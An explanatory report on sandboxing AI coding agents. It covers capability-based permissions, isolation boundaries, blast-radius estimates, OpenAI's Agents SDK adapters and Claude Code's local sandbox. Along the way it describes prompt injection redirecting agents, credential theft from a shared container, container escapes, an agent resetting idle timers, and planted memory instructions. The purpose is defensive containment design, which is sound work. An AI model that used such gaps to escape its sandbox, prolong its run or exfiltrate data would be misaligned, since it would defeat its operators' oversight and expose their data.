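# Sandbox permissions for AI agents: code execution, files, network, time limits and deletion

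## What a sandbox lets an agent do, and who decides

An AI agent is a language model together with software that calls the model, carries out the actions it proposes and returns the results. A coding agent can usually use a shell to run almost any command a programmer could type. A sandbox is an execution environment that limits what the code inside it can read, change, contact and consume. Developers put agents in sandboxes because nobody has reviewed the commands before they run. A web page or source file that the agent reads may also contain planted instructions that redirect it, an attack called prompt injection.

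Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to run a project's tests. The model proposes one command to install the project's dependencies and another to run the tests. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) uses this pair of steps to show why a single fixed set of rules fits agents badly. The installation needs network access and write access to the package folder, but the tests should have neither. Letting the agent run the tests therefore involves deciding which programs may start, which files they may touch, which machines they may contact, how long they may run, and who may delete what they leave behind.

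### Runtime, adapter and backend

The runtime, which OpenAI calls the harness, is the software around the model that runs the agent loop, offers the tools and starts sandboxes. The backend is the system that provides the sandbox, such as a local process, a container system like Docker, a virtual machine or a hosted service. The sandbox adapter is the code that translates the runtime's requests into the calls and settings of one backend. A runtime can have many adapters, as OpenAI's Agents SDK does, and a request such as "no network" then becomes a different setting on each backend.

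If a backend has no setting to match a limit the developer has set, an adapter can refuse to start the sandbox (fail closed) or start a weaker one, which leaves the developer with a false idea of the limits. Sandlock, the Linux sandbox that Wang and Zheng built, fails closed. At startup it checks which version of the Landlock protection feature the kernel (the core of the operating system) supports, and it refuses to run if that version is older than the one it needs.

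The agent has some influence over all this. The model's tool calls shape what the runtime requests, and code in the sandbox can change anything the sandbox lets it write to, including files the runtime may later read, such as a repository's standing instructions to agents. Neither the model nor the code should be able to change the adapter's settings or the backend's enforcement, but whether they can depends largely on where the runtime runs.

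OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents*, a guide for developers, says that putting the runtime inside the sandbox is convenient for prototypes, but warns that orchestration and model-directed code then share one boundary. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design at the company that kept the runtime, the session log and the sandbox in one container. Generated code ran in the same container as credentials, so a prompt injection only had to get the model to read its own environment. An attacker with those tokens could then start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic moved the runtime out of the container and put the tokens where code in the sandbox could not reach them.

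Later designs also have this problem. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined four popular general-purpose agents and found that all four enforced file access at the same privilege level as input processing. An attacker who takes over the component that reads untrusted text therefore has the same privileges as the component that controls file access.

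### Capabilities and ambient authority

Most programs get their permissions from the account that starts them. A test suite that a developer launches from a terminal can open any file the developer can open, including private keys, because the operating system checks which account is running the program, not what the program is for. A program has ambient authority when its permissions come from where it runs or which account runs it. Many coding agents appear to work this way. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) reports a survey of 80 people in which fewer than 40 percent of the 68 who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. Prasakis recruited respondents through personal and university networks and treats the result as anecdotal.

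A capability is an explicit right to do a named thing to a named resource, and someone has to grant it. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder defined it as "an unforgeable ticket" that proves its presenter may access the object named on it.

Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* illustrates the difference with two Unix commands that both copy a file. With `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the shell passes `cp` two strings, and `cp` must open the files itself. Since the strings could name any file, `cp` needs all of the user's authority over the file system. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens both files and passes `cat` their file descriptors, which are all the authority the copy requires. On an ordinary Unix system, `cat` still runs with the user's full authority, but the copy would work even if the system took away everything except those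 two descriptors.

*Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) showed how to remove a Unix process's excess permissions. A process that enters Capsicum's capability mode loses access to global names such as file paths and process numbers. Its child processes inherit the restriction, and none of them can lift it. With a capability for the directory `/lib`, such a process can open `libc.so.7` but not `../etc/passwd`. Ordinary Unix descriptors grant more than they seem to, since a program with a read-only descriptor can still change the file's permission settings. Capsicum therefore wraps descriptors in a mask of roughly 60 separate rights. A capability derived from another can carry only a subset of the original's rights.

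These controls aim for least privilege, Saltzer and Schroeder's principle that every program should run with the fewest privileges its job requires. In their account, its main benefit is limiting the damage from an accident or error. They also preferred specifying what is permitted to specifying what is forbidden. A mistake in a list of permitted things usually blocks something useful, so somebody notices, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden things allows access that may go unnoticed in normal use. An allowlist applies this preference by naming the permitted destinations or paths and refusing the rest.

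*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies the concept of capabilities to coding agents. It defines a capability as a pair, written Cap[*e*, φ], where *e* is a type of effect (read, write or execute) and φ is a test on the arguments. A capability covers a proposed tool call if the call has effect *e* and its arguments pass φ. For a write, φ checks that the path is within a permitted folder, after resolving symbolic links and ".." steps that might disguise the true location. The runtime, not the model, holds the session's capabilities.

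*AGENTCAP* (2026) points out that under session-wide permissions, an instruction planted by prompt injection need not bypass any explicit check, because the agent already has the authority to carry it out. Narrower capabilities limit the damage such an instruction can do but can't eliminate it, since a run that is allowed to rewrite the project can also ruin it. Permissions can also expire. PORTICO, the design in *Lingering Authority* (2026), withdraws them when a subtask ends.

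### The rights

The right to execute code determines which programs an agent may run. *Authority Is Not a String* handles this by parsing each shell command and comparing it with a permitted set. Wang and Zheng don't consider such matching containment, because hostile code can rename or reimplement a forbidden tool. Their case is stronger when the sandbox contains a general-purpose language, since an agent allowed to run Python can effectively run anything that can be written in it. A list of permitted programs still catches accidents, but protection against an attacker has to come from limits on file and network access.

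File rights divide into read, write and mount. Mounting attaches outside storage, such as a folder on the developer's machine or a cloud bucket, so that it appears inside the sandbox. Changes to a writable mount alter the original files and remain after the sandbox is gone, so Prasakis counts only the unmounted part of the host's file system as protected. Read access also carries a risk because, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes, anything an agent can read may also leave through the model's output. For writes, Sandlock has a useful intermediate setting that captures a command's changes and can then merge them, discard them or keep them for inspection.

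Egress, the network traffic leaving the sandbox, has three settings: none, allowlist and open. Wang and Zheng note that an allowlist entry for one internet address may also admit an attacker's service at the same address, so their sandbox, Sandlock, also allows rules on the web host, path and request method. To apply these rules to encrypted traffic, the sandbox has to decrypt it, which requires programs inside to trust the sandbox's own certificate authority. Sandlock also looks up each permitted host name once, at the start, and keeps the answer, so an attacker can't redirect traffic by later pointing an approved name at a different machine.

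A sandbox can have three kinds of time limit. A per-command limit stops a single command that hangs, such as a test waiting for input that never comes. An idle limit ends a sandbox that has received no work for a set period. A total-lifetime limit ends the sandbox at a fixed age, even if it is busy. A developer who sets only one of them leaves gaps. A background program can keep running after the command that launched it has ended, and an agent can keep resetting the idle timer by sending a trivial command every few minutes. The lifetime limit stops both, but it also cuts off legitimate work that runs long. Memory and process counts need separate limits.

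Ending a run can mean four things. Stopping a sandbox ends its processes, while pausing it suspends them so that they can resume later. Deleting the compute removes the container or virtual machine, and deleting stored data removes the volumes, snapshots and files that would otherwise remain. The last two are easy to confuse but have very different consequences. In Anthropic's later design, a container can fail at any moment and the runtime can start another, because the session log is stored elsewhere. A log or volume deleted without a backup can't be replaced this way.

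A destruction right is the authority to delete a sandbox, its stored data or a resource outside it. It can be as narrow as any other capability. In Capsicum, for example, a program can hold a descriptor for one process it started, and closing the descriptor ends only that process. Authority over backups needs stronger separation from the agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* places the power to remove snapshots in a separate administrative domain, which the agent can't reach through its normal requests for more permission.

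Who holds these rights also depends on the service. According to *Architecture*, OpenAI's page on its Agents API, the company creates and manages any sandbox it hosts. A customer who connects an outside environment is responsible for starting it, shutting it down and preserving any files worth keeping. In the test example, the agent's code has to run programs, read files and write some. It doesn't need to mount storage, open the network, extend a time limit or delete a volume, so those rights can stay with the runtime or the people who operate it.

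### Isolation boundaries

All of these rights depend on a boundary that holds. Common boundaries differ in how much they share with the host, the machine that runs the sandbox.

Process rules share the most with the host. The command runs as an ordinary process on the host's kernel, often under the developer's account, and the kernel blocks particular actions. Landlock on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS work this way. If a rule is missing or too loose, the code can access whatever the account could reach through that gap. If the kernel has an exploitable bug, the code may take control of the host. Process rules start quickly, which helps because an agent may issue dozens of short commands a minute. Wang and Zheng put startup at about 6 milliseconds for Sandlock, against roughly 300 for Docker without administrator rights.

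A container gives a process its own view of files, processes and network, but it shares the host's kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026) says that a kernel bug in one container is therefore a bug in all of them. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) likewise argues that agents running generated code need more than a standard container, since one kernel vulnerability is enough to escape it. An escape exposes the host and every other container on it.

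A user-space kernel is a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program between the code and the host. The best-known example is gVisor, and gVisor's *Security Model* states that its purpose is to defend against kernel bugs. Its central component, the Sentry, intercepts the code's system calls (requests to the kernel) and handles them itself. The Sentry can make only limited calls to the host's kernel. An attacker who breaks the Sentry gains its access to the host, but still has to get past the host's kernel using only those calls. Programs that make many system calls run more slowly in this kind of sandbox.

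A small virtual machine, or microVM, shares even less with the host. The code runs on its own guest kernel, and a bug in that kernel exposes only the guest. To reach the host, an attacker must escape the virtual machine monitor, the program that runs the guest. An escape exposes the host and potentially its other guests. Firecracker, which Amazon uses for its Lambda service, is one such monitor.

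This order is not a strict ranking of safety. Prasakis accepts that containers are weaker than microVMs but leaves open how Seatbelt compares, since that depends on the assumed attacker and the quality of the implementation. The type of boundary also doesn't determine how many tasks share it. The isolation unit is whatever gets its own boundary, whether a command, a session or a whole cluster. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends one short-lived sandbox per session, because a sandbox that persists across users can carry contamination from one to the next.

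Even a sandbox with a perfect boundary leaves a way out through the access it permits. gVisor's documentation warns that an attacker doesn't need to escape a container if the host offers an exploitable service over the network, and adds that "a sandbox is not a substitute for a secure architecture."

### The reach of a failure

The reach of a failure is everything that one misbehaving or compromised run could read, change or delete. The following rule for estimating it is this report's own, not a published standard. It counts deletion as a change.

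1. Start with what the isolation unit can change.
2. Add what shared services let it change.
3. Add what its credentials permit.
4. Treat everything added as a new starting point, and repeat until nothing new appears.

If *R*₀ is what the isolation unit can change, then *R*ₙ₊₁ = *R*ₙ ∪ *S*(*R*ₙ) ∪ *C*(*R*ₙ), where *S*(*R*ₙ) is what someone who controls *R*ₙ can change through shared services, and *C*(*R*ₙ) is what they can change with the credentials available there. The count ends when a round adds nothing. Repeating the count for what the run can read gives an estimate of disclosure.

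The repetition is an old idea. Saltzer and Schroeder asked whether a user called O'Hara had any way to access a certain file. Answering this requires checking O'Hara's present access, then O'Hara's power to change the access rules, then the power to change who may change them. Miller and Shapiro separate permission, which is direct, from authority, which includes effects through others. If Alice may read a file and sends Bob copies, Bob has authority to read it without permission. They note that an estimate based only on the arrangement of permissions is conservative, because it can reliably rule out authority but can't confirm it. Likewise, a resource inside the count is only at risk, while one outside it is safe if the list of connections is complete.

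*Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation* (2026) uses a more elaborate version. It gives each service *v* a weight *w*(*v*), measures the impact of a compromise as Σ *w*(*v*) over all the services reachable from it, and then weights each impact by the probability of that compromise. Few teams running an agent have those probabilities, but they can usually list what is connected to what.

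If 100 runs each have a separate container, share nothing and hold no credentials, a run that goes wrong can affect only its own container, as long as every container boundary holds. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) give the underlying reason in *Capability Myths Demolished*: passing rights along cannot connect two things that had no path between them before.

If all 100 runs share one writable cache of installable packages, they don't each have to download the same files, but the faulty run can replace a package. Any other run that installs that package then executes the altered code in its own container, so the reach rises to the cache and at most 100 containers in this batch. The number may be lower because some runs may have finished or may never install the package, but later batches that use the cache are also at risk. If the runs can only read the cache, and a separate trusted process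 fills it, the reach falls back to one container.

An experiment in *Airlock* (2026) suggests that such spread is hard to stop once it has begun. In a simulated home service, a planning agent wrote a corrupted schedule that an assistant agent read. When the alert came early, rejecting the faulty output at its source kept all 45 answers correct. After the assistant had read the schedule, the same measure let through 13 tainted lamp commands per run, as many as doing nothing.

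Finally, suppose the cache is removed and the faulty run holds a token that can delete three databases. The failure can then reach one container and three databases. Replacing the container with a microVM would not reduce that reach, because the databases accept the token from anywhere. If the cache is restored, a failure that starts in a run without the token can spread through the cache to the run that holds it, and from there to the databases.

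| Arrangement of the 100 runs | Containers within reach | Also within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing shared, no credentials | 1 | Nothing |
| One writable cache | 100 | The cache |
| One token, held by the faulty run | 1 | Three databases |
| Writable cache, token in any one run | 100 | The cache and three databases |

These figures assume that the boundary holds. If the faulty run exploits a kernel bug, the first row should instead list the host and every container on it, which may be all 100, so it is worth counting again on the assumption that the boundary fails.

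An agent's permissions also include what it can do through credentials kept outside the sandbox. Many agents call tools through servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside services. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that an agent that logs in to such a server gains access to every tool it exposes, without a separate credential check for each, and that those tools act with the server's own ambient privileges. Anthropic's vault keeps tokens out of the sandbox, and a proxy uses them on the agent's behalf, so an attacker cannot steal a token and use it elsewhere. But a request from the sandbox to delete a database can still succeed if the proxy forwards it.

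## OpenAI's Agents SDK: one agent, many sandbox providers

The OpenAI Agents SDK is a Python and TypeScript library for building agents. Since April 2026 it has included sandbox agents, which run commands and work on files in a sandbox of the developer's choice. A developer can define an agent once, try it on a laptop, and later move it to Docker or a hosted service by changing the run configuration. The agent's starting files carry over well, but rules on network access, running time and deletion mostly do not, because each provider has its own settings for them.

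OpenAI lists nine sandbox clients, its name for adapters. Unix-local runs commands directly on the developer's Mac or Linux machine, and Docker runs them in a container. The other seven connect to hosted services: Blaxel, Cloudflare, Daytona, E2B, Modal, Runloop and Vercel. The list has not changed since May 2026, when OpenAI's documentation still described sandbox agents as a beta feature. The current guide no longer has that warning. OpenAI released version 0.26.0 of the Python package on November 24, 2026, and according to its *Release process/changelog*, the leading zero means the SDK is "still evolving rapidly."

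### The runtime and the sandbox

The SDK's runtime runs in the developer's application, where it handles approvals and stores the state of the run. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) recommends keeping the runtime separate from the sandbox for the same reasons that apply to Anthropic's later design. The separation helps protect credentials, and a run can survive the loss of its sandbox because the SDK can restore saved files in a new container and continue from the last checkpoint.

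OpenAI's *Self-hosted sandboxes* explains that OpenAI operates the runtime for its Agents API, a service separate from the SDK, and that a customer can connect an outside environment by running a program called the executor in it. The executor runs commands and reads and writes files when the runtime requests it. With the SDK, the developer instead controls the runtime and chooses the backend, and so decides almost every permission discussed below.

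### What each piece controls

A sandbox agent has six main pieces, and each affects different permissions.

| Piece | What it contains | Permissions it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent definition | Instructions, tools and default settings | The account that runs the agent's commands |
| Manifest | The starting workspace | Which files are present, who may use them, and what storage the sandbox mounts |
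| SDK capabilities | Tools and behaviour for the model | Which tools the model can call |
| Sandbox client and its options | The connection to one backend | Network, lifetime and deletion, where the backend supports them |
| Session | The live sandbox | Keeps the settings it started with, with few changes possible |
| Saved state | Records for resuming a run, and copies of files | What remains after the sandbox ends |

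The manifest can copy files from the host, fetch a Git repository, mount cloud storage, set environment variables and create user accounts. Its entries must have paths inside the workspace, so an entry can't use `..` to reach a location outside it. Since version 0.17.0, the Python package has copied local files only from the runtime's working directory, unless the manifest explicitly grants another path. OpenAI's *Concepts*, part of the TypeScript documentation, recommends granting the smallest path needed and making shared inputs read-only.

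The manifest can also set ordinary file permissions. The separate `runAs` setting determines which account runs the agent's shell commands, file reads and edits. These settings control access to files in the sandbox, but not the model's access to outside services. The SDK saves the values of environment variables with the sandbox's state unless the developer marks them as ephemeral, so an access token saved this way can outlast the sandbox.

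Even the manifest is not fully portable. OpenAI's *Sandbox clients* compares support for six kinds of remote storage. The Docker client can mount all six and the Vercel client can mount none, while the Modal, Cloudflare and Blaxel clients can each mount three. A developer who moves an agent from Docker to Vercel therefore has to supply any mounted data another way, such as by copying it into the workspace.

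### How a run gets its sandbox

At the start of a run, the SDK obtains a session and works out what the workspace should contain. The SDK capabilities can then adjust the manifest. The SDK assembles the model's instructions from its standard sandbox prompt, the developer's instructions, text supplied by the SDK capabilities, rules about remote mounts and a list of files. Finally, it connects the tools to the session and starts the agent loop. The mount rules only inform the model, so to prevent writes, the developer has to set the mount itself to read-only.

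The SDK chooses a session in this order:

1. If the developer supplies a live session, the SDK uses it.
2. Otherwise, if the run is resuming from a `RunState`, the runtime's saved record of a run, the SDK resumes the sandbox session recorded there.
3. Otherwise, if the developer supplies saved session state separately, the SDK resumes from that.
4. Otherwise, the SDK creates a new session. It uses the manifest for this run if there is one, and the agent's default manifest if not. A snapshot, which is a saved copy of an earlier workspace, can supply the starting files.

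The SDK applies a new manifest in full only when it creates a new session. If a developer removes a folder of customer records from the manifest, a run that resumes an earlier session can still read that folder, because the SDK does not rebuild the old workspace from the new manifest.

Changing the manifest of a live session does not solve this either. The SDK can add ordinary files and folders, but it can't remove entries, add or change mounts, or alter the workspace root, environment variables, users or groups. The developer could delete copied files by hand, but a snapshot can bring a copied folder back. Withdrawing a mount through the SDK requires a new sandbox. Snapshots skip mounted storage, though, so sensitive data is easier to withdraw if the developer mounts it instead of copying it.

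Several agents can share a live session. OpenAI suggests sharing when an agent only explores the calling agent's files, since this avoids creating another sandbox. It recommends a separate sandbox for an agent that changes files freely or runs untrusted commands. But an exploring agent with a shell can change files too, and a failure in either agent can affect the other's work.

### Why removing a file tool does not remove file access

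OpenAI uses "capability" to mean a feature that a developer attaches to a sandbox agent, not an explicit right to a resource. The SDK has five built-in capabilities. Shell lets the model run commands, and Filesystem adds tools for editing files and viewing images. Skills supplies prepared instructions and scripts, Memory stores lessons from earlier runs in files, and Compaction shortens long conversations. They all change the agent's tools or behaviour, but none sets a network rule or a maximum lifetime for the sandbox.

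By default, an agent has the Filesystem, Shell and Compaction capabilities. If the developer supplies a list, it replaces these defaults, so an agent given only Shell has no dedicated editing tool. It can still read a file with `cat`, edit one with `sed -i`, or do both with a short Python program. Removing the editing tool doesn't change the account that runs these commands or the permissions on the files.

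One of OpenAI's examples depends on this. It gives an agent Shell as its only SDK capability, puts two business documents in the workspace, and tells the agent to review them and cite their file names.

The developer can remove file access by taking away every tool that runs code, keeping the files out of the sandbox, or running commands under an account that can't open them. Removing Filesystem, like using a list of permitted programs, may still prevent some accidents, but it won't stop an agent that follows a planted instruction to use the shell.

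Memory's read-only mode has a similar gap. It stops the SDK from generating new memories after a run, but the memory files are in the workspace by default, so a shell command can edit them unless their permissions prevent it. The SDK adds a summary from these files to the model's instructions at the start of later runs. If the workspace persists, an instruction planted in one run can reach the model in a later one.

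### Network, time and deletion settings

According to the Python reference page, also called *Sandbox clients*, every client must be able to create, resume and delete a session, and to read back its saved state. The function that creates a session accepts a snapshot, a manifest and an `options` object, and each client defines its own options. There is no common field for network access or lifetime.

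As a result, changing providers can remove limits without raising an error. OpenAI advises developers to keep the agent, manifest and SDK capabilities the same and swap the client and its options. If the old options blocked network access, the swap removes that rule. The new client can't raise an error about the missing rule because it never received it.

If a developer doesn't set a network rule, the sandbox often has open internet access. This is the default for E2B, a company that hosts sandboxes, for Vercel's *Sandbox firewall*, and for the sandboxes that OpenAI hosts for its Agents API. The *Docker backend* of OpenClaw, another agent runtime, is safer because it blocks outbound network access by default. Vercel lets developers change the rules while a sandbox is running, and suggests opening the network to fetch data, then closing it before starting untrusted code. This would suit the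 earlier example of installing dependencies and then running tests.

Time limits vary by adapter. The SDK can limit the number of turns, but a turn is one model step, so this does not limit how long commands run. E2B has a default limit of 60 seconds per command and a separate limit for the whole sandbox. Its adapter for Vercel's AI SDK, another toolkit for building agents, turns off the 60-second limit for two kinds of call so that long builds can finish. NVIDIA's adapter for E2B has a default limit of 180 seconds. A command that hangs could therefore stop after three minutes with NVIDIA's adapter but continue until the sandbox expires with E2B's, even though both use the same backend.

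If the developer gives the SDK a client, the SDK creates the session and closes it after the run. If the developer supplies a live session, the developer's code must close it. Closing a session does not always delete the sandbox. Daytona's client deletes it by default, but the `pause_on_exit` setting keeps it so that it can resume later. E2B turns on its setting of the same name in its example for OpenAI's SDK.

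Deleting a sandbox doesn't necessarily end the agent's work either. If the runtime tries to resume a Daytona sandbox that has expired or no longer exists, Daytona's client creates a new one from the same configuration. Stopping an agent for good therefore requires both deleting the sandbox and preventing the runtime from resuming it.

### One test run on three backends

Suppose a developer wants an agent to run a project's tests under six rules. The agent may write to its workspace but to nothing outside the sandbox. It may read one data folder on the host and no other host files. It may contact one package mirror, a server that supplies copies of software packages. Each command may take up to 120 seconds, and the sandbox may last up to 30 minutes. Only the runtime may delete the sandbox.

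The table rates each rule on Unix-local, Docker and E2B. "Enforced" means the SDK or the client's documented options can set the rule and the backend can stop code from breaking it. "Partly enforced" means code may get around the rule, or the backend supports it but the SDK's documented setup does not include it. "Impossible to express" means no documented setting can express the rule, although a developer might enforce it by other means.

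| Rule | Unix-local | Docker | E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write only inside the sandbox | Partly enforced | Enforced | Enforced |
| Read only one host folder | Partly enforced | Enforced | Enforced |
| Contact only one package mirror | Impossible to express | Impossible to express | Partly enforced |
| Stop each command after 120 seconds | Impossible to express | Impossible to express | Partly enforced |
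| End the sandbox after 30 minutes | Impossible to express | Impossible to express | Enforced |
| Let only the runtime delete the sandbox | Partly enforced | Enforced | Enforced, except at expiry |

OpenAI says Unix-local sessions run in a workspace on the host, with weaker isolation than Docker or a hosted service. The damage a command can do therefore depends heavily on the permissions of the account that runs it. The developer can use `runAs` to choose an account with few permissions, if the host can switch to it. Without a separate account, a faulty command may be able to delete the workspace or stop the runtime.

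A local adapter could enforce more of the six rules than the documented settings for Unix-local allow. Helix Agents, another toolkit, uses Seatbelt on macOS and Bubblewrap on Linux to restrict where local commands can write, and it can also block their network access.

A Docker container has its own file system, and the developer can mount the data folder as read-only. Code can write to other folders in the container, but files written there disappear when the runtime deletes the container. The agent can't delete the container from inside unless the developer gives it access to Docker's control interface.

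The network and time rules are harder. For the Docker client, OpenAI documents settings for the container image and for exposed ports, which let programs outside the sandbox connect to a service inside it. Neither setting restricts outbound traffic or running time. Docker itself can turn the network off completely, as OpenClaw does by default. Allowing access to only one mirror requires an additional component, such as a proxy that forwards approved requests. Docker's *Policies* describes rules for individual hosts, but they apply to a separate Docker product, not the ordinary containers that OpenAI's client uses.

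**E2B.** The developer can set a 30-minute limit with `timeout=1800` (in seconds). When the time runs out, E2B kills the sandbox by default but can pause it instead, so the developer should check which action the client requests. The developer can copy the data folder into the sandbox, leaving the original out of reach, or put the data in a cloud bucket and mount it as read-only. If the program that mounts the bucket runs inside the sandbox, its credential may be there too. That credential should also be read-only, since code that finds it could otherwise write to the bucket directly.

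E2B's own interface accepts lists of allowed and blocked destinations, but its example for OpenAI's SDK can only turn internet access on or off. A developer could start the sandbox with internet access off, then use E2B's interface to allow the mirror before the agent starts work. Rules based on host names apply only to web traffic, which is enough for a typical package mirror. The example also has no setting for a per-command time limit, although a client for E2B can provide one, as NVIDIA's adapter does.

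The last two rules conflict slightly, because E2B has to end the sandbox itself when the 30 minutes are up. This exception is useful if the runtime crashes before deleting the sandbox. A Docker container may then keep running until somebody notices, whereas E2B's time limit still applies. On both backends, the agent can delete any file it can write to. The rule about deletion protects only the sandbox itself, so the runtime should copy out important results before the run ends.

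OpenAI's hosted sandboxes, which belong to the Agents API and not the SDK, have the opposite strengths to Docker with a well-written cleanup script. Customers can list up to 100 exact host names that a sandbox may contact. If a listed host redirects a download to another host, that host needs its own entry. A session that inherits a network policy from a template can narrow it but not broaden it, much as a derived capability in Capsicum can't gain rights.

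But these sandboxes have no setting for a 30-minute lifetime. OpenAI may delete one after an hour without activity or keep-alive signals, and customers can't change that period. The customer's application could request deletion after 30 minutes, but the service may reject the request while a command is finishing. The application would then have to try again, so the sandbox could last longer than 30 minutes.

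### What an adapter should do with an unsupported rule

When a provider can't enforce a setting, an adapter can refuse to start the sandbox, start it with a warning, or silently start a weaker one. OpenAI writes that a client unable to enforce the manifest's metadata, identities or mounts "should fail early instead of silently ignoring that part." This is a sensible default, but it doesn't cover the package mirror or the 30-minute lifetime, because the manifest contains neither.

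Adapters should refuse in those cases too. Agents often run unattended, so a warning may go unread until long after private data has left the sandbox. Weakening the rule silently is worse because there is no warning to read.

A strict policy would make agents less portable. The test run above would not start on Unix-local or Docker, and a frustrated developer might delete the rules altogether. It would be better to let the developer waive a specific rule for one backend in the run's configuration. The developer could then accept an open network while working with harmless data on a laptop, and keep the rule for production. Reviewers could see the exception, and neither the model nor code in the sandbox should be able to add one.

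A stricter rule is sometimes an acceptable substitute. If Docker can't limit network access to one mirror, the adapter could offer to turn the network off, and the developer could install the packages in the container image beforehand. At worst, a test fails because it can't download something. Shortening the sandbox's lifetime from 30 minutes to 15 is riskier because it could destroy results that the runtime hasn't yet saved. An adapter shouldn't make that change without the developer's consent.

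Some missing limits matter less than others. If the backend can't stop individual commands but enforces the 30-minute lifetime, a warning may be enough, because a hung command can waste at most half an hour. If the backend leaves the network open, it is better to refuse to run, because nobody can recall data once it has left the sandbox.

For this to work, the common interface needs fields for network access and time limits, and each adapter has to declare which of them it can enforce. The runtime can then check whether the backend can enforce the rules before any code runs. Fabric Harness' *Sandbox connectors*, which describes adapters for another runtime, already tells adapter developers to enforce command, network and time limits before launching work. But its checklist leaves each developer to do this separately, so an omission in one adapter is easy to miss.

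A backend may also fail to enforce a rule it accepts. Vercel promises to block traffic to any domain not on a sandbox's allowlist. In October, *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the security company AIR had found a flaw in Vercel Sandbox's network filtering that could let data reach unapproved destinations. Developers should therefore keep unnecessary secrets out of a sandbox even when its allowlist is short.

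### A smaller adapter contract

Some toolkits leave most of these rules out of the adapter. Strands Agents' *Sandbox* describes an interface with six operations: running a command, running code, and reading, writing, deleting and listing files. The developer creates the sandbox separately and connects the agent to it, for example by giving the name of a Docker container.

The interface includes an optional time limit for each command, which can be used to set the 120-second rule that OpenAI's documented Docker settings lack. It has no operation for changing the network, setting a lifetime or deleting the sandbox, so code that uses only this interface can't open the network or delete the container by mistake. The person or script that creates the container has to set those rules, and the interface provides no standard way to check them.

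A small interface also doesn't prevent confusion between tools and permissions. Strands Agents explains that developers can replace the standard shell tool with a stricter one, but its example only changes the tool's description, with instructions to run read-only commands and not to modify files. It adds no restriction to the shell. If the model ignores the description, the container's file permissions and mounts still determine what it can change.

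## Claude Code's local sandbox: file and network rules on the user's own machine

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, usually runs directly on a developer's computer. Unlike a hosted sandbox, which contains only what somebody puts in it, that computer already holds private keys, saved logins and unrelated projects. The agent's commands run under the developer's account and have the same access, so the developer has to remove some of that access without breaking the compilers, package managers and test programs the agent needs.

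Anthropic introduced Claude Code's local sandbox in October 2025, in *Beyond permission prompts*. It uses process rules, so it doesn't need a container or a virtual machine. It can also enforce a list of permitted hosts, which OpenAI's documented settings for Unix-local don't support. But the sandbox is off until the developer turns it on, and it covers only part of what Claude Code does.

### What runs inside the sandbox

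The sandbox applies to shell commands and the processes they start. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's built-in file and web tools run outside it, as do local MCP servers and hooks (commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points). A sandbox rule against reading a folder therefore stops `cat` but not the built-in Read tool, and the list of permitted hosts doesn't limit the tool that fetches web pages. In OpenAI's SDK, by contrast, an agent whose file tool has been removed can still reach files through the shell.

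For files, a developer can close the gap with a permission rule that denies reading, which Claude Code applies to its own tools and adds to the sandbox's settings. A more thorough solution is to run all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime, the open-source package on which the shell sandbox is built. Anthropic considers the shell sandbox insufficient on its own for fully unattended runs.

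### File rules on macOS and Linux

The sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS. On Linux it uses bubblewrap, as Helix Agents does. Seatbelt works from a profile, a list of rules that the kernel checks when a process tries to open or change a file. Bubblewrap gives the command its own set of mounts, with most of the disk read-only and a few folders writable.

Child processes inherit the limits, as Anthropic explains in its earlier guide, *Sandboxing*. If `npm test` starts Node, and Node starts a script that tries to delete files, the script can delete only what `npm test` could. Claude Code doesn't need to recognise the script or predict its behaviour. Wang and Zheng's objection to lists of permitted programs doesn't apply here, because renaming a program doesn't change what the operating system lets it access.

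A Seatbelt rule can cover a file that does not exist yet, because Seatbelt checks each write when it happens. But Bubblewrap can only mount something that exists. To block writes to a missing file on Linux, the sandbox puts an empty, read-only placeholder at that path while the command runs. A rule that allows writes to a missing folder has no effect on Linux, so the developer has to create the folder first.

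By default, a sandboxed command can read almost the entire computer, but it can write only to the working directory, a temporary directory and any folders the developer has added. Reading is allowed except where a rule blocks it, and Anthropic supplies no built-in list of credential files to block.

This is convenient because development tools read libraries and settings from many parts of the disk, but it has the weakness Saltzer and Schroeder saw in lists of forbidden things. If the developer forgets to block a key file, every command keeps working and the key stays readable. On a machine with valuable credentials, it is safer to block reads from the whole home directory and then allow the project folder. This works because Claude Code applies the rule with the narrower path.

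A sandboxed command can also erase any ordinary file in the project, including work the developer has not yet committed to Git. In the mode that approves sandboxed commands automatically, Claude Code still sends deletions of critical paths through its usual permission checks, but most project files are not classed as critical. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, has a separate setting that allows reading and writing but not deletion, according to Anthropic's May 2026 engineering post *How we contain Claude across products*.

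### One allowed request and one refused request

A sandboxed command can reach the network only through a proxy, which runs outside the sandbox on the same computer and forwards traffic only to permitted hosts. On Linux, the command runs in its own network namespace, a separate set of network interfaces with no connection to the developer's network. On macOS, Seatbelt blocks all connections except the one to the proxy.

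Suppose the agent runs `npm ci` to install a project's dependencies, and the developer has already allowed `registry.npmjs.org`.

1. Claude Code starts the command with environment variables that contain the proxy's address.
2. npm reads the variables and asks the proxy for a connection to the registry. On Linux, a relay program called socat carries the request out of the sandbox.
3. The proxy compares the host name with the lists of denied and allowed domains, and finds it on the allowlist.
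4. The proxy looks up the registry's address. It would refuse the connection if the name led only to local addresses, such as the developer's own machine.
5. The proxy opens the connection and passes encrypted data in both directions. npm checks the registry's certificate itself.

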